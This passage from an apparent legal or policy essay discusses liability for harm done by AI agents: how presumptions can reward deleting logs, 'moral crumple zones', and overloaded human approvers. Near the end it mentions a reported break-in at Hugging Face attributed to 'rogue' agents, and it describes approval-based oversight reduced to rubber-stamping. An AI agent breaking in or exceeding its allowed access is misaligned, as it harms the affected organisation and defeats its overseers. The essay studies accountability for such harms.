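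A badly designed presumption could encourage operators to destroy evidence. Suppose an operator has a 95% chance of losing in court if its log shows its agent doing harm. If it has no log, the court presumes against it, and it has a 40% chance of rebutting that presumption. Deleting the log then reduces its chance of losing from 95% to 60%. A separate penalty for deleting records could remove this advantage, but operators also have good privacy reasons to delete records, so they would need to know in advance which ones to keep and for how long.

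The objections are strongest against a rule that applies to every operator who might have been involved, and much weaker once a victim has evidence connecting a particular operator's agent to the harm, such as a signed request or a broker's record. It seems fair to require that evidence first, then make the operator produce its log, and presume against the operator only if it fails to do so. The presumption should cover only what the log would have shown. If agent 17's log is missing, a court might presume that the agent read the false report before it sold, but not that the lender would otherwise have left the loan in place, because the log could not have shown that.

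### Blame for the nearest human

When something goes wrong in an automated system, the blame often falls on the person closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the person takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the staff relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the pumps cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the staff made the accident worse, but points out that they acted on wrong information from a badly designed control room,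 and that managers had ignored earlier trouble with clogged filters.

People who supervise AI agents are in a similar position. An employee who has to approve 500 of an agent's actions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. If one of those actions turns out to be a disaster, the log will show that the employee approved it. The approval may pass the but-for test, and the employer may find it convenient to stop the investigation there.

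Blame can also shift towards the machine. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to describing the Hugging Face break-in as the work of "rogue" agents. They argue that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour, rather than on how managers designed and ran the tests, risk helping the company defend itself. Blaming either the employee who approved an action or a "rogue" agent can distract from the people who decided what the agent could access and how closely to monitor it.

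Any burden of proof placed on operators should fall on the organisation that runs the agent, not on the employee who was supervising it. Before blaming the employee, an overseer should find out how much time that person had, what was on the screen, and whether the employer would have accepted a refusal. The employer can answer these questions from its own records more easily than the employee can.
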